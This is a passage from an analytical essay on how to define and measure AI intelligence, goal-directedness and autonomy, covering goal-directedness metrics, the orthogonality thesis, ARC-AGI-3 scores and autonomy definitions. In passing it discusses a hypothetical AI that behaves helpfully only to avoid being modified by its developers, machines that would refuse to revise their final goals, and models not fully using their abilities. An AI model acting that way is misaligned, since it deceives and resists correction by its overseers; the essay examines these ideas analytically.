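Here p is the forecast probability of the move the mouse actually made, n is the number of moves available, and the logarithms are natural. When an animal makes several decisions in a row, the terms for all of them are added.

The best forecast for this mouse is that it will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The forecast's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing between two directions gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish these last two cases: always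 approaching the cheese and always avoiding it.

They tested the method on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. In a second experiment, the agent always made the best moves, but they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Its score for reaching the target fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. When they had the computer search for the goal that best explained the behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if only those were its goal.

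The lectern would score zero on this measure because it has no options and nothing it does affects where it stands. But the measure doesn't refute the second premise. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any agent that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be to perform exactly the actions it performs. They avoid this by letting the tester define goals in terms of something other than the agent's actions, such as the cheese. They also mention, but don't adopt, the option of penalizing complicated goals. Either way, a person has to make a choice that the system's behavior doesn't determine. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

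The measure also does not distinguish goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through an intermediate step, it will seem at least as goal-directed toward the step as toward the target. For example, if a mouse has to press a lever to get cheese, pressing the lever will seem to be at least as much its goal as getting the cheese.

A further weakness is that a low score may be due to incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate trying from succeeding. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they calculate it as

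GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

where the achievable result is what the system would get if it made full use of the abilities that it has. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. A clumsy system that does its best can score 1.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. It is sensible to measure every block many times, since the average of 16 measurements has only a quarter of the typical error of a single one. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers built by somebody who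 made errors of that size, and compared these with the model's own towers.

With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, while the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17, but its towers average only 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random stacking that its measuring skill allowed.

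Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on this task and three others, 30 times per setting. The other tasks were dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite distractions and random slips, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models did not fully use their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it had to decide on the towers first.

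The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its full ability. All eight models are now obsolete, and none reasoned at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues tried some models that do, but those models kept making up the environment's replies.

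The distinction between ability and effort still holds. A system can fall short because it can't find the best action or because it doesn't try to, and an ordinary test score combines the two. Under the CNAS definition, which is about ability, a capable system that doesn't try is still intelligent, however poor its results.

Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only effort toward the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be making an excellent choice for the goal of building a decent tower quickly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticizes the 2024 measure on conceptual and technical grounds, and it doubts that looking for goals inside a model will work any better,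 because researchers would be searching for objectives they have not specified. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations with many agents.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for examining a system's internals as well as its behavior. A system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully because helping serves that goal, for instance if it expects its developers to modify it otherwise. While this continues, the right and wrong goals predict the same actions, so we cannot use Dennett's stance to tell which one the system has.

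That is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out a system's goals, but a much smaller one for the definition of intelligence, because a tester can name the goal before the test starts. Although any behavior is perfect for some goal, hardly any works well in twenty different environments for a goal that somebody else chose. The lectern, for example, cannot win at chess or find a way across town. If a system does badly, the tester still has to ask whether it was unable to reach the goal or was pursuing a different one. Tests of the separate steps, like those with the blocks, help to answer that.

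### Goals not worth having

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the example of a machine whose only final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the machine were clever enough, it might turn the whole planet into paper clips, and it would be supremely intelligent by the definition in the CNAS primer. To many people that seems absurd. They argue that intelligent beings examine their goals and drop the foolish ones, and that because this machine never does, it lacks part of intelligence and the definition must be wrong.

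Bostrom answered in 2012 with the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A thermostat is too simple to have a complex goal such as tax reform, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long if it could rewrite its own program.

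A chess program makes the thesis easy to believe. One part looks ahead to the positions that might arise, and another scores them. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores and leaves the search unchanged, the program will search just as deeply for the quickest way to lose.

Critics can reply that a chess program understands only chess, whereas a machine that understood the whole world would also understand ethics and see that making paper clips does not justify destroying a planet. Such a machine probably would understand ethics, in the sense that it could predict which actions people condemn and explain why. The dispute is about whether this knowledge would change what the machine does. A skilled con artist, for example, knows how the victims will feel and cheats them anyway. David Hume and his followers hold that reason can show us how to get what we want but cannot by itself make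 us want anything. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that a fully rational being who recognizes a moral reason must be moved by it.

Bostrom tried to avoid this question by making his thesis about intelligence rather than rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who cares about pain in the usual way, except that they don't care about pain on any future Tuesday. This person would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the person intelligent, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and the person may be superb at both.

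It is fair to object that this definition wins the argument by giving "intelligence" a narrow meaning. But the narrow meaning covers more than critics tend to allow, because most of what people call goals are means to other goals. A shop manager who aims for higher sales when every sale loses money is mistaken about how to earn a profit. An intelligent system would find that mistake and drop the sales target. It could also notice that two of its goals conflict, or that its instructions make no sense in a new situation. Only final goals escape this kind of criticism, because they are not meant to serve any further goal.

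The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible, so it does not imply that brilliant machines with terrible goals are likely. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Such training may well make skill and decent goals go together in practice, but the thesis implies that this won't happen automatically. Everitt and colleagues add that ethics often requires an agent to pursue a goal only up to a point. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A designer can include this limit in the goal by ranking an honest loss above a fraudulent gain, but has to think of doing so.

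Officials have a practical reason to leave good goals out of the definition of intelligence. If good goals were included, a company could offer proof that its system was brilliant as evidence that it was safe. Under the CNAS definition, proof that a system is intelligent doesn't show that it is safe, so officials still have to ask what it is trying to do. People also separate intelligence from good goals in ordinary speech. They call a fraudster clever without approving of fraud, and use other words, such as "wise", for someone who wants the right things.

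### Answers that somebody else worked out

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation as well as any person but had, in Block's view, the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Any intelligence the machine shows is its programmers' intelligence.

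Block raised this objection against the idea that sensible conversation proves intelligence, but it applies to choices generally. A table that lists the best action for every situation never falls short of the best choice. Legg and Hutter's theory treats an agent as a rule for choosing the next signal, so the table and the person whose answers it contains are the same agent and get the same score. If the table is not intelligent and the person is, intelligence must involve more than the quality of choices.

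The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation had only 1,000 characters, with just two sensible options for each, there would be 2^1000 possible conversations, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block accepted this but said it was irrelevant, because the question is what "intelligence" means, and a machine that is impossible to build can still show that a definition is wrong.

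That is a good answer in philosophy, but the problem is less worrying for someone testing real machines. A real table has to be small, so it will fail as soon as the tester goes beyond the situations it covers. For example, the complete solution to checkers is useless for chess. Requiring success "across many different environments" therefore largely excludes the tables that Block wanted to exclude, provided that the system's makers did not know the environments beforehand.

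Two AI researchers concluded that intelligence should be defined by learning instead. Pei Wang, whose objection to unlimited resources Legg and Hutter rejected, defines it in *A General Theory of Intelligence* as a form of adaptation driven by experience, which allows a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system changes its solutions as its experience grows, whereas an ordinary computer program always gives the same solution to the same problem, much as a simple animal always responds to a stimulus in the same way. Wang calls systems that don't adapt "instinctive". Of two otherwise equal systems, the more intelligent is the one that adapts faster, accepts more kinds of information or uses its resources more efficiently.

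Block's machine is instinctive by this standard, which seems right. But so is a chess program that has stopped learning, even if it beats every human player. Wang welcomes this result, pointing out that computers already solve many problems better than people do without seeming intelligent. The result is awkward for policy, because a weapon or trading program with fixed, excellent responses can do as much harm as one that is still learning, and an official would want a word for how good those responses are.

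François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In Chollet's view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of a task or supplying enormous amounts of practice. A measure of intelligence must also consider what a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from those it had practiced. If two students reached the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. By this definition, Block's table has no intelligence, because it acquires no skills.

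### The ARC-AGI scores

The ARC Prize foundation maintains the ARC-AGI tests, which it describes as measuring "skill acquisition efficiency". In the first two versions, the solver had to find the pattern in a few examples. The third, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things out. Chollet (2026) explains that the games involve no language or outside knowledge beyond the basic concepts that people share, and that people can solve all of them.

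The scoring follows from the definition. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test divides the number of actions a good first-time player needs by the number the machine needs, then squares the result. If the person takes 10 actions on a level and the machine takes 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Blind trial and error therefore earns almost nothing. A machine gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person.

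At the launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.37 percent. The same tests produced something close to a real case of Block's machine. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game with software that people had written by hand for that game. It scored zero on an unfamiliar game, so most of the skill belonged to the people who wrote the software.

Scores later rose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It reached 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person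 on 96 percent of levels.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score. The table combines the highest scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and its analysis of Astra with standard scores, mostly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

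People who used Chollet's definition in March to argue that AI models were skilled but not intelligent can no longer make that argument, at least for games of this kind. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each game as it played, rather than looking up stored answers, and recorded them in a compact notation of its own. When it could write and run code, it built tools for particular games, such as a maze solver to which it later added a model of moving guards.

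The scores in the two columns differ because a model without a record of its earlier reasoning has to work out some things again. Whether the adapter counts as part of the system is for the buyer to decide. For someone who will use the model with the adapter, the higher score is the relevant one.

The test may not measure everything that Chollet's definition requires, because it counts a model's actions during a game but not its practice beforehand. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.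 Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same type. If Opus 5 was trained that way, some of the increase in scores since March reflects skill gained from practice that developers provided, which Chollet wanted to exclude. However, people who have played video games since childhood have also practiced, and their scores are not adjusted for it.

The test's score doesn't account for computation either. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, whereas the human players got $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The model learned from very little experience but at a high cost, so it would count as less intelligent under Wang's definition, which includes limited resources, than under Chollet's. ARC Prize does not call the result artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while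 much of the real world has neither. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

### Right on average

Expected value is an average, and so are most test scores, but a person who hands a task to a machine wants to know whether it will succeed this time. Two machines with the same average can differ greatly in that respect. One may fail only on a few recognizable kinds of task, which its users learn not to give it, while the other may fail on any task without warning. The critic concludes that if intelligence is only the average quality of choices, a machine can be highly intelligent and still unfit for any job that matters.

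Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If each step of a job succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*. The name plays on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge. Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 20 categories such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

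Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was simple, an ordinary person could answer it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question they kept became the first in a family of four, and the other three change its wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

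Eighteen models took the exam, answering each question more than once. On a single attempt, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly. They reached 100 percent if one success in repeated attempts was enough, but averaged only 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best by that standard, with 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the scores for succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

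Those results are evidence that the best models have the abilities in question but don't always use them successfully. The block-stacking tests found something similar, but the cause here is probably different. Questions about pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A model that misreads the letters in a picture can reason correctly from them and still get the wrong answer.

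Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, the 85.8 percent does not measure how reliable leading models are on easy questions in general. The exam also uses single questions, so it does not measure how often an AI agent completes a long task.

The best defense of the definition is that expected value takes reliability into account if outcomes are given the right values. Suppose one program fills 99 percent of prescriptions correctly and gets the rest dangerously wrong, while another fills 95 percent correctly and passes the rest to a pharmacist. If a correct prescription counts as 1, a dangerous error as −1,000 and a referral as −1, the first program averages 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 per prescription and the second averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The second program chooses far better by expected value. A test that only counted correct answers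 would wrongly rank it lower, because it would treat a referral the same as a dangerous error.

This defense doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone deciding what to delegate to a machine has to predict how it will behave, and even a well-chosen average doesn't show where it will fail. A tester needs to report how consistent the machine's choices are as well as how good they are on average.

### Amending or replacing the definition

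Two of the objections call for amendments. In most tests, the tester can avoid having to attribute a goal to the system by stating the goal in advance. To account for unreliability, tests must measure consistency as well as average performance. With both changes, intelligence is the ability to consistently determine the best course of action for a stated goal, in environments that are new to the system as well as in familiar ones. The definition includes new environments because of Block's table.

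Requiring an intelligent system to have good goals would replace the definition with a different concept, closer to wisdom. Wang and Chollet would also replace the definition, because they think a machine that chooses perfectly but no longer learns has little or no intelligence. Testing in new environments brings the CNAS definition closer to theirs, because a system can do well in an unfamiliar environment only if it can learn there or already knows something that applies. The definitions still differ on machines that do a fixed job extremely well. Under the CNAS definition, such a machine's good choices count as intelligence, while Wang and Chollet ask how it came to make them.

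## Three meanings of autonomy

Critics of the CNAS definition of intelligence mostly disagree about a single property of machines. Autonomy poses a different problem because writers use the word for several properties and sometimes switch between them within a paragraph.

The Defense Science Board (2016) did this in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a report on how the Pentagon could make more use of autonomous machines. The board first writes that autonomy results from the "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within specific boundaries. Two sentences later, it writes that an autonomous system must be able to "compose and select among different courses of action" by itself to reach its goals, using what it knows about its surroundings and its own condition.

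Delegation is about what people have allowed a system to do, while composing and selecting courses of action is about how the system works out what to do. Two years later, Scharre and Horowitz called nearly the same ability intelligence. The main difference is that they required the *best* course of action, while the board accepted any that serves the goal.

A system can meet one of the board's conditions and fail the other. A soldier who arms a land mine delegates a decision to it, but the mine follows a fixed rule, so the board would call it automated. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors within 30 seconds, selected courses of action but had no authority to treat anybody. The board lists this advisory software as a commercial example of "autonomy at rest", meaning autonomy that exists only in software.

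The board knew that the word was troublesome. It adds that, strictly speaking, nothing is fully autonomous, not even a human being, so it will sometimes describe a system's capabilities as autonomous instead of the system itself. A few pages later, it lists "goal definition" among the abilities that machines may acquire only in the long term. Defining goals is a further property, since a system can choose among courses of action without setting the goal they serve.

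Three definitions keep these ideas apart:

- **Granted freedom**, the sense used so far, is what people permit and enable a system to do without their approval or intervention.
- **Self-sufficiency** is the ability to get a task done without help, whether or not anyone allows the system to do it.
- **Goal-setting autonomy** is the ability to form or revise one's own goals instead of receiving them.

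Granted freedom depends on other people's decisions, so a manager can greatly expand it just by sharing a password. Self-sufficiency and goal-setting autonomy are abilities, so changing only the permissions doesn't change them. The board's "compose and select" describes a fourth property, intelligence, which often helps a system be self-sufficient but is distinct from self-sufficiency.

### Getting a task done without help

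Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-sufficiency. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, by the control engineer Panos Antsaklis, defines it relative to a set of goals, G, and a set of uncertainties in the system and its surroundings, U. A system is autonomous if it can achieve every goal in G without outside intervention, whatever happens within U. The goals may include a probability, such as staying stable 95 percent of the time.

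Antsaklis insists on naming both sets because "autonomous" on its own is as vague as "optimal", and anything is optimal with respect to something. Cruise control is autonomous for the goal of holding a steady speed in gusts of wind and on gentle slopes, but not on a steep hill. A driverless airport train and a driverless car both carry people from one place to another, but the train's task is much easier because its track keeps nearly everything out of the way. Most of the train's remaining uncertainty comes from passengers getting on and off, while the car has to handle pedestrians, weather and other drivers.

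The definition doesn't specify how the system manages this. Antsaklis writes that "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". A fence along the track is another way. A better fence could make the airport's train more self-sufficient, but the train would be no better at making decisions.

Antsaklis also proposes a score that multiplies the size of the set of goals by the size of the set of uncertainties. The score is hard to use for comparing systems. Suppose one delivery robot can do two jobs in six kinds of weather and another can do four jobs in three kinds. If we measure size by counting, both score 12, but neither could replace the other. We can safely compare two systems only when one can handle everything the other can and more.

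The definition doesn't include authority, although Antsaklis notes that the Greek word behind "autonomous" implies both "capability and authority for self-government". Under this definition, a system that loses permission to act is just as autonomous as before.

A more direct measure of how much help a robot needs comes from Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. They consider everything the robot might do from every possible starting situation within a time limit, and calculate

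fulfillment = successful runs / all possible runs

A robot with a fulfillment of 1 never needs help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room from getting too warm can reach 1 if its air conditioner is powerful enough, even though it can do almost nothing else.

Their simulations also show that a robot can make good decisions without being self-sufficient. A robot had to cross a 17-by-17 grid through narrow gaps beside an irregular wall. It gained 2 points for reaching the far corner and lost 1 whenever it moved toward a wall. It went in the intended direction only 40 percent of the time. Goodrich and colleagues computed the best policy for these conditions. Around one square near the start, the policy was to keep returning to that square, because the likely collisions outweighed a distant reward. The robot was making the best choices available, but it would have needed someone to carry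 it across. Fulfillment was high in a second version, in which the steering worked 90 percent of the time, the time limit was longer, and the robot gave more weight to later rewards.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. People use the first meaning when they describe somebody who can live independently. They use the second when they call part of a country an autonomous region, even though it may depend on the capital for most of its budget.

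A machine can have one of these properties without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers managed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom is mainly a burden on its operators.

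Bradshaw and colleagues say that a machine's freedom needs to be in balance with its abilities, but that a capable machine with plenty of freedom can still cause trouble if nobody can tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Abilities also depend on the situation. A household thermostat works very well at home, but its designers never meant it to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica.

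Self-directedness is close to granted freedom, but "freedom from outside control" is broad enough to include choosing one's own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that other researchers define autonomy by the ability to generate one's own goals. They treat this view as a version of self-sufficiency, which seems wrong because a system can have either ability without the other. A dishwashing robot might never need help even though it never chooses a goal, and a toddler chooses goals all day but still needs someone to make lunch.

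### Setting one's own goals

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". For Kant, autonomy was the capacity to give oneself the law. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' usage "oddly weak" by comparison. A self-driving car chooses how to reach its destination safely and efficiently, but somebody else gave it that purpose. An agent with what Totschnig calls full autonomy could decide by itself to pursue, say, knowledge or justice.

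Kant's own idea was more demanding, because the law an agent gives itself had to be a moral principle that holds for every rational being. Someone who takes up gambling on a whim has set a goal but is not acting autonomously in Kant's sense. Goal-setting autonomy, as defined here, requires only that the agent can form or revise its goals, even bad ones.

AI researchers have drawn a similar line between means and goals. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, divides an agent's autonomy from other agents into executive autonomy, over means, and motivational autonomy, over goals. A drone that picks its own route to a destination set by its operator has only executive autonomy. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same division but calls the two kinds weak and strong autonomy.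 Castelfranchi also argues that autonomy is always a relation. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, describe an agent as autonomous from particular others, for a particular goal and a resource it needs, and otherwise as dependent on them.

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) went further and argued that people regard a creature as intelligent because of its autonomy, not its skill at solving problems. Many people would call a dog intelligent, or even a worm, but not a chess computer, although no dog can play chess. They wanted to know what the computer lacks. Unpredictability can't be the answer, because on the standard scientific view dogs and computers both obey deterministic laws. The computer doesn't lack a goal either, since its goal is to win.

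They answer that the chess computer has a "one-track mind". An autonomous system has several top-level goals, which are not just steps toward another goal, and chooses which one to pursue. Some of these goals must also be conditions that it maintains. A child asked to do the dishes is finished when the sink is empty, but a maid told to keep clean dishes in the cupboard is never finished. Covrigaru and Lindsay list ten such features, including surviving in a changing environment and needing no further programming. All ten are matters of degree, and they concede that autonomy is ultimately "in the eye of the beholder".

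They do not require an autonomous system to create new goals. The Unix operating system acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. A person who chooses between watching television and going to the movies makes an autonomous decision, even though both options already existed. In a deterministic system, they argue, every goal either comes from outside the system or arises as a step toward an existing goal, so no goal is new in any deep sense.

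This is a good argument against requiring novelty, since it would apply equally to people. But choosing among existing goals is too weak a standard for goal-setting autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner has to keep the floor clean and its battery charged, and it switches between these goals according to a rule its makers wrote. If a fixed ranking settles every such choice, the ranking is the real goal, and cleaning and charging are ways of serving it. Totschnig makes the same criticism of a later model, in which an agent sets its own agenda but always by a preference ordering it was given. To have goal-setting autonomy, an agent must be able to revise the ranking.

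Covrigaru and Lindsay's evidence is also about how people use words. It may explain why a worm seems more alive than a chess computer, but it doesn't show that the worm is better at choosing what to do. They accept this, writing that simple organisms can be autonomous with limited intelligence.

### Can a machine revise its final goal?

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Bostrom, doubt that a rational machine would ever revise its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would always judge the change to be a mistake. No goal ranks above a final goal, so none could justify the change. Bostrom's paper clip machine would therefore keep making paper clips however clever it became, and a machine that started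 out devoted to humanity would stay devoted.

People do seem to change their final goals. Someone may give up a political cause after many years and live for their family instead. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution and society have left people with a jumble of competing motives, so such a person never had one final goal. A properly designed machine, they say, would have one. Totschnig thinks this reply is right about some people but doubts that it explains every such change.

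Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs. An agent understands its goal in terms of what it knows about the world, so its understanding of the goal may change as it learns. In an example Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the paper clip machine has used up all the paper and all the people. The machine has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip if nobody can ever clip anything with it, and its original instructions may not contain the answer. Totschnig argues that new knowledge can also change whether an agent considers its goal valid.

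The example proves less than Totschnig needs. A machine that decides that useless wire doesn't count may behave very differently, perhaps keeping some paper and people around. But it is still trying to make paper clips, so it has interpreted its goal rather than replaced it. The point about validity is more promising, but a machine can reject a goal only by some standard. Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision‑Making* and summarizes the view as one in which a system's values control how its goals change. If those values never change, they are the machine's real final goal, and the finality argument applies to them instead.

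The finality argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the agent has a single well-defined final goal. Developers train today's language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and nobody has shown that this produces one consistent ranking of those goals. Such a system may resemble a human being with jumbled goals more than the ideal machine. Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible in principle, not that anybody could build one in 2020, and the argument makes that possibility hard to rule out.

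Warnings about AI often concern goal-setting autonomy, which readers may easily mistake for granted freedom. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They say they do not oppose autonomous AI as such. They borrow a 1990 scale on which the lowest-level systems achieve set objectives, middle-level systems adapt to changes in their environment, and top-level systems develop their own objectives.

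Their definition combines a machine's ability with people's decision about how much freedom to give it, and one of their examples shows that the two should be treated separately. They write that autonomous weapons at the middle level would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversaw them. Those weapons could not set their own goals, so if the warning is right, the danger would come from the freedom people gave them.

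### When nobody keeps authority over the goals

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) proposes defining autonomy by who has authority over a system's goals, regardless of where the goals came from. The definition relies on a mandate, which is a record of what an agent may do on somebody's behalf that the person creates and can revoke. An agent is delegated if such a mandate is in force and autonomous if nobody holds one.

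Ferreira distinguishes this authority from the origin of the goals and from ownership, which people often confuse with it. If a company gives a machine a fixed goal and permanently gives up authority over how the machine pursues it, the machine is autonomous, even though it did not choose the goal. An owner may be able to switch a machine off without having authority over what it does while it is running.

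This reverses the Defense Science Board's usage, in which autonomy results from delegation. Ferreira defines an agent that acts under delegation as not autonomous. Cars that are usually called autonomous are delegated agents in Ferreira's scheme, because their owners set the destination and can override the trip. An AI agent that completes a coding task for a developer is also a delegated agent. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

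The scheme is useful for deciding who is responsible for a machine's behavior. While a mandate is in force, the person who holds it is responsible, and otherwise the owner is. But the scheme is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine is. A game program on an isolated computer counts as autonomous, while an AI agent with access to all of a bank's accounts does not, as long as the bank keeps its mandate. The authority to revoke a mandate is also different from the power to stop the machine. Ferreira recognizes this and wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

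### Four test cases

Four cases show how much the choice of meaning matters. A crew sets a missile's coordinates before launch and cannot call it back. A brilliant engineer is in prison. A soldier has orders to hold a bridge. An AI agent has the passwords to a company's servers but often misreads error messages and picks the wrong repair.

| Case | Granted freedom | Self-sufficiency | Goal-setting autonomy |
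|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | One action, which nobody can stop | High for reaching the coordinates | None |
| Prisoner | Very little | High for work outside, low in the cell | High |
| Soldier | Moderate, within orders | Moderate, with support from the unit | High, though orders restrict its use |
| AI agent | Wide | Low | Little or none |

An officer deciding whether to launch the missile should think about granted freedom. The missile can do only one thing, but the launch is the last moment when anybody can prevent it. Self-sufficiency is less helpful because it depends on how the task is described. A missile that corrects for the wind is self-sufficient for reaching its coordinates, but not for destroying a truck that may have driven away. In Ferreira's scheme, the missile is probably too simple to be an agent, so it is neither autonomous nor delegated in the way an agent can be. The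 commander could still withdraw the missile's authority in mid-flight, but the missile would land in the same place.

A prison guard who wants to know what the engineer can do this afternoon also needs to know about the engineer's granted freedom. A parole board deciding whether to increase that freedom needs to know about the other two properties. It will ask whether the engineer could earn a living, which is a question about self-sufficiency, and what the engineer now wants to do with life outside. The board has to judge self-sufficiency by conditions outside the prison, because even a very intelligent prisoner depends on others for food. People considering whether to lift restrictions on an AI system are in a similar position to the parole board. The system's good behavior under restrictions is only partial evidence of what it would do without them.

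A soldier sent to hold a bridge decides where to stand and when to take cover, but not whether the bridge is worth holding. In Castelfranchi's terms, the soldier has executive autonomy but not motivational autonomy. Whoever plans the supplies also needs to know how self-sufficient the soldier is, and even elite soldiers depend on others. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but relies on a team, which relies on the rest of the Navy.

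For questions of blame, the ability to set goals matters most. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can reject that goal, and a court may punish one who obeys. The missile cannot set or reject goals, so the people who chose its target are responsible for that choice. The same reasoning applies to present AI systems. Bradshaw and colleagues note that only people bear responsibility for what machines do, and giving a machine wide permissions does not change that.

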